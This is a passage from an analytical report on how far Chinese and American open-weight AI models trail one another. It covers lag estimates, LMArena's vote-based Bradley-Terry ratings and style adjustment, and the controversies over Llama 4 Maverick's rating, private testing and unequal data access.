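Raschka's gap of about three months between the two models is the difference between their lags behind closed models, 93 and 177 days. It runs from 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score, to 1 September, when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a month earlier, the gap would have been a month shorter without any change in Kimi or Ergo.

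The direct lag of 27 days holds only if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese open-weight model to reach 323.

Kimi K3 is the obvious earlier candidate, but it probably scored below 323. Raschka puts it 95 days behind closed models on the day its weights came out. If it had scored 323 or more, the first closed model to match it would have been Fable 5 or a newer model, so its weights could not have come out before 12 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already tested Kimi K3 by 17 July, so the weights would have come out at least eight weeks after the test. That would be a long wait, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights took twelve days.

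GLM-5.3 is an unlikely candidate, given its results against Ergo. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the other leading model with public weights when version 5 launched, is harder to rule out. The name of its latest update ends in 1017. If that means 17 October and the model had reached 323, Ergo's lag would be 45 days. The lag is therefore at least 27 days, and probably close to that.

If Ergo had scored just below Kimi K3, its lag would have been counted from the release of that model's weights and would have been months instead of weeks. Ergo even scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own unpublished software tasks, by 65.4 to 58.6, but Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses and may have built a model that suits them particularly well.

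## LMArena: rankings from users' blind votes

Users of LMArena, now called Arena, write the prompts and vote on the answers, so a model's rating measures how often people prefer it to other models. The site has no fixed set of questions and no answer key.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the site and labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site also discards votes on prompts that ask a model to identify itself, and limits how often a popular prompt can count.

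### From votes to win rates

A plain winning percentage would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings, which assigns each AI model a strength π. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give its formula for the chance that model A beats model B:

*P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)*

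LMArena fits the strengths to all the votes and publishes them as ratings (R) on the Elo scale, where 400 points mean ten times the strength (π = 10^(R/400)). Leaving ties aside, this gives:

*expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))*

A 10-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model 51% of the time, a 100-point lead 64% and a 200-point lead 76%.

Aigazine (2025), a news site, reported LMArena's ranking of open-weight models from early October 2025. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 ranked first with a rating of 1422, and Google's Gemma 3 27B was the best American model with 1363. (The article confuses the MIT licence with the university, but both ratings are within 4 points of those in LMArena's own table of 5 December (*Text Arena*, 2025).) A 59-point gap means users would prefer GLM-4.6 to Gemma about 58% of the time. The top four Chinese models were within 5 points of each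 other, which is effectively a tie.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 9 points below Gemma 3 27B, although both test-based indexes rank it as the strongest American open-weight model of 2025.

Votes also depend on how an answer looks. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the calculation: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form:

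*log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)*

The fit estimates γ, the effect of style on votes, from the same votes as the models' strengths, and the adjusted rating uses only the strengths. For length, the style difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), so 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 is a tiny one (0.02).

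Length influenced votes far more than formatting did. After adjusting for both, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings and Llama 3.1 405B, then the best American open-weight model, rose substantially. The adjustment can also overcorrect, because a longer answer may be better if it explains more, and the calculation can't fully separate useful explanation from padding.

### The open-weight ranking from 2023 to 2025

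The December 2025 table ranks older and newer models on one scale, so it can show which country's open-weight models would have led at earlier dates. It lists developers and licences but not model names, so the names below come from matching it with a later ranking, Arena (2026).

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Lead | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Yi-34B, 1184 | WizardLM 70B, 1185 | US, 1 | 50% |
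| Early July 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1263 | Gemma 2 27B, 1287 | US, 24 | 53% |
| End of July 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1263 | Llama 3.1 405B, 1335 | US, 72 | 60% |
| End of September 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5, 1306 | Llama 3.1 405B, 1335 | US, 29 | 54% |
| End of December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 1357 | Llama 3.1 405B, 1335 | China, 22 | 53% |
| End of January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 1396 | Llama 3.1 405B, 1335 | China, 61 | 59% |
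| End of March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 1396 | Gemma 3 27B, 1365 | China, 31 | 54% |
| End of May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 1418 | Gemma 3 27B, 1365 | China, 53 | 58% |
| 5 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1428 | Gemma 3 27B, 1365 | China, 63 | 59% |

These are later ratings of old models, not the ratings users saw at the time. They are consistent with Aigazine's report that Google led the open-weight ranking in July 2024, with Nvidia and Meta also in the top three. On the December 2025 scale, Google's Gemma 2 27B has a rating of 1287, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B has 1278 and Meta's Llama 3 70B has 1276. Aigazine must be describing the weeks before 23 July, because Llama 3.1 405B came out that day and more than doubled America's lead.

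China's lasting lead starts with DeepSeek-V3 on both LMArena and Epoch AI's index. For autumn 2024, before that model's release, Epoch's scores show a tie, while LMArena's show a clear American lead.

By October 2025, the top five developers in the open-weight ranking were all Chinese: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the delivery company Meituan. That list included only one model per developer, which made American models look closer to the top than they were. In the full December table, 29 Chinese open-weight entries rank above Google's Gemma 3 27B, though some are reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model.

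### Llama 4's two ratings

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417. On the scale of the December table, that rating would have placed Maverick 21 points above DeepSeek-R1 and put an American model back in the lead.

The rating belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customised to please voters and that differed from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for users to inspect, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

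The downloadable version is rated 1327 in the December table, 69 points below R1 and 8 points below Llama 3.1 405B from the previous summer. The 90-point difference between the two Mavericks is approximate, because LMArena changed its calculations between the two ratings. But it is larger than any lead in the table above, and it came from tuning one model for the site's voters.

### Private testing and unequal data

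Singh and colleagues found that such testing was common. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of several is more likely to have been raised by chance.

How much this adds to a rating is disputed. The paper reports in one place that a simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another that the gain was about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

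The researchers also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is noise because the error ranges overlap, but this doesn't answer the objection, since a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The other complaint was that some developers get more data from the site than others. Developers can use the site's prompts and votes to train their next model, and they collect more if they have more models on the site or their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles. The 29.7% excludes fully open-source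 models, which the paper counts separately at 8.9%. Including them brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To test how much LMArena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. When the data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. It still suggests that developers can train models to appeal to the site's users, as Meta had just done.

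Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian company that competes on the site with its own open-weight models. LMArena said that any developer could test privately and that Cohere itself had tested nine models.

These flaws probably make the Chinese lead look too small. The heaviest private testers and the companies with the most data were American. Google and OpenAI could also have used what they learned from their closed models to tune Gemma and gpt-oss. Private testing alone probably had little effect, since the researchers saw only one private test of Gemma 3. Even if Gemma 3 had gained the full 11 points, removing them would raise GLM-4.6's expected win rate in October 2025 only from 58% to 60%.

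The rankings could be biased towards Chinese models if those models do better on Chinese prompts. But only 6.2% of prompts were in Chinese in January 2025.

LMArena has since changed some of its practices. In September 2025 it began marking the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough votes come in after release. It also gives less weight to battles between models that appear often.

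### The gap in 2026

Google's Gemma 4 31B brought America much closer to China. On 14 May, Arena (2026) gave it 1498 for coding prompts, while China's best model on that list, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, had 1527. The gap between the two countries was therefore 29 points, which gives GLM-5.1 an expected win rate of 54%. Gemma was 2 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In November, Arena rated Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1487 (±4 points) and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1485 (±10) on prompts of all kinds. The best American open-weight model was still Gemma 4 31B, at 1452. China's lead had shrunk from 63 points to 35 in a year, and the best Chinese model's expected win rate against the best American one had fallen from 59% to 55%.

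This comparison doesn't include Ergo, which Amazon had not yet released, and probably doesn't include Muse Spark Open, since the table has no open-weight Meta model above 1425. Both are among America's strongest open-weight models, so the lead could be smaller in December.

The style adjustment also affects which Chinese model comes first. In an Arena ranking without it, an open-weight Xiaomi model placed 11th overall, ahead of every other open-weight model. In one with it, Xiaomi's best open-weight model placed 31st, behind both Kimi models, although the two rankings are from different days.

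### Why votes show a smaller gap than tests

Gemma 4 31B was almost 15 points behind Kimi K2.6 on Artificial Analysis's index in April 2026. In LMArena's November ratings, Gemma is 9 points behind, which means users prefer Kimi 51% of the time. The error ranges overlap, so the two models could be tied.

One reason is that most people's questions are too easy to reveal differences between good models. When LMArena launched a separate ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified, and those prompts produced larger differences between models. If one model wins 90% of the votes on expert prompts and half of the rest, its overall win rate is 0.055 × 90% + 0.945 × 50%, or about 52%. That is a lead of 15 rating points, compared with 382 on the expert prompts alone.

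Users also reward qualities that tests don't measure, such as how clear and pleasant an answer is. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model that gave China the lead on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2024, is rated 1160 in the December 2025 table. That is 12 points below Llama 2 70B, a much older model without reasoning training. Microsoft's Phi-4, which briefly led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index, is 80 points below Llama 3.1 405B. In the November 2026 ratings, the non-reasoning version of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3-235B is 22 points above the reasoning version.

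The format also leaves out much difficult work. Singh and colleagues note that the site capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents or large amounts of code. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for models working as agents, which uses signals such as retries and users expressing disapproval, not just votes.
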